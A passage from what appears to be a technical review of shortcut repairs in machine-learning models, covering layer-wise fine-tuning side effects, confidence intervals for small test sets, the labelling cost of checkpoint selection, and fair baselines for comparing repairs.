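| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Feed-forward blocks | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| Attention matrices only | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
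| Gate and up matrices only | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

Much of the loss seems to come from a change in how the models answer. After its feed-forward blocks were trained on counting, LLaVA-OneVision described one picture with "There are 2 photos in the photo". The more likely a model was to produce numbers in captions, the more accuracy it had lost on the other benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.84). Some of the lost accuracy returned when the model was then trained on a different skill, so the knowledge was still there.

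The experiments involved teaching skills, not removing shortcuts. Both recipes also leave the vision encoder unchanged, although some shortcuts start there. Still, choosing which layers to train is easy to add to any fine-tuning repair and requires no extra training. Training the attention matrices was slightly faster than training adapters, at 1.46 samples per second against 1.27, but full matrices need more memory.

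These results are also a reason to repeat the tests after further training. General ability can recover while the shortcut comes back, as misalignment did in some of the experiments on fine-tuning updates. A team that plans monthly updates should run at least one update and repeat the tests before it relies on the repair.

### How small test sets mislead

Suppose a repaired model gets 20 of 25 held-out cases right. Its measured accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/25) = 0.08. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 16 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 64% to 96%.

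This formula is itself unreliable for small samples. If the model gets all 25 right, the interval has zero width, as if 25 cases could prove that a model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the formula below a few hundred cases. One alternative is the Wilson interval,

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *p* the measured accuracy, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96. It gives 61% to 91% for 20 correct answers and 87% to 100% for 25. In a comparison of methods, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Wilson and the similar Jeffreys interval did best on right-or-wrong scores.

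The accuracy gap between two groups is noisier than a single accuracy figure because it combines the error of two estimates. With 25 cases in each group and accuracies of 80% and 60%, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 25 points. Reducing that margin to five points takes roughly 600 cases per group. Several images made from one case don't count as separate cases, since a model that misreads the scene in one image will probably misread it in the others.

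Worst-group accuracy also tends to come out too low when groups are small. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of eight groups, and each group has 25 cases, the lowest of the eight results will average just under 70%. A repair that changes nothing can therefore appear to help the worst group when the team retests that group on new cases.

Comparing the two models' answers to the same questions makes better use of a small test. Suppose the repair fixes six answers and breaks one, which raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, so the 20-point improvement could easily be luck.

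### The labels behind the best checkpoint

Researchers often report the training checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Li and colleagues did this in the car experiments, even for methods that use no cue labels in training.

Someone has to label the groups in that validation set. In the car data, one image in 400 has both a misleading background and a misleading object. Finding 25 such images in a random sample would take about 10,000 labelled images, and finding 250 would take about 100,000. This work is easy to overlook on benchmarks because their validation sets come with labels and often with balanced groups.

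Using group labels to choose a checkpoint also affects the result. Just Train Twice, for example, performed much worse without them. A paper that describes a method as free of group labels should therefore report how it performs at the last checkpoint, or at one chosen by ordinary accuracy. A team that uses group labels to choose a checkpoint needs separate labelled cases for the final test.

### Comparing repairs fairly

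*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that researchers rarely compare a repair with the relevant alternatives, and that methods assume different amounts of information about the shortcut. A fair comparison starts from the same base model and gives every method the same budget, which should cover tuning runs, generated data, labels and extra compute per query.

The check should also cover whether the repair relied on knowledge of how the test was made. Alavi's automated method reached 93.5% worst-group accuracy when it had access to the exact editing operations used to build the standard bird benchmark, compared with 86.3% for group DRO. It reached only 80.0% when an image generator made the edits instead.

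Most repairs have a setting for strength, such as the share of edited examples or the size of a penalty. Running each repair at several strengths gives a curve of group gap against ordinary accuracy. A single point can't show whether a repair is better or just stronger. Suppose a team gets these results:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 92% | 30 points |
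| Repair A | 88% | 12 points |
| Repair B | 91% | 18 points |
| Fine-tuning update × 0.8 | 91% | 25 points |
| Fine-tuning update × 0.5 | 89% | 12 points |

Repair A has a smaller gap than repair B, but halving the fine-tuning update gives the same gap as repair A with higher ordinary accuracy. Repair B has a smaller gap than a scaled update with the same ordinary accuracy, so it has an effect that a partial return to the base model does not.

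The scaled models have weights *W*_original + *α*ΔW, with *α* between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues found that this kind of averaging preserved general ability well, but the best *α* depended on the task. Stopping fine-tuning early is another simple baseline.

The simplest baseline for a repair that selects edits is to use all of them. Alavi tried this on natural language inference with 12 kinds of rewrite. Training on all 12 scored 64.7% on McCoy and colleagues' test, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training and at most 62.8% for methods that searched for the right rewrites.
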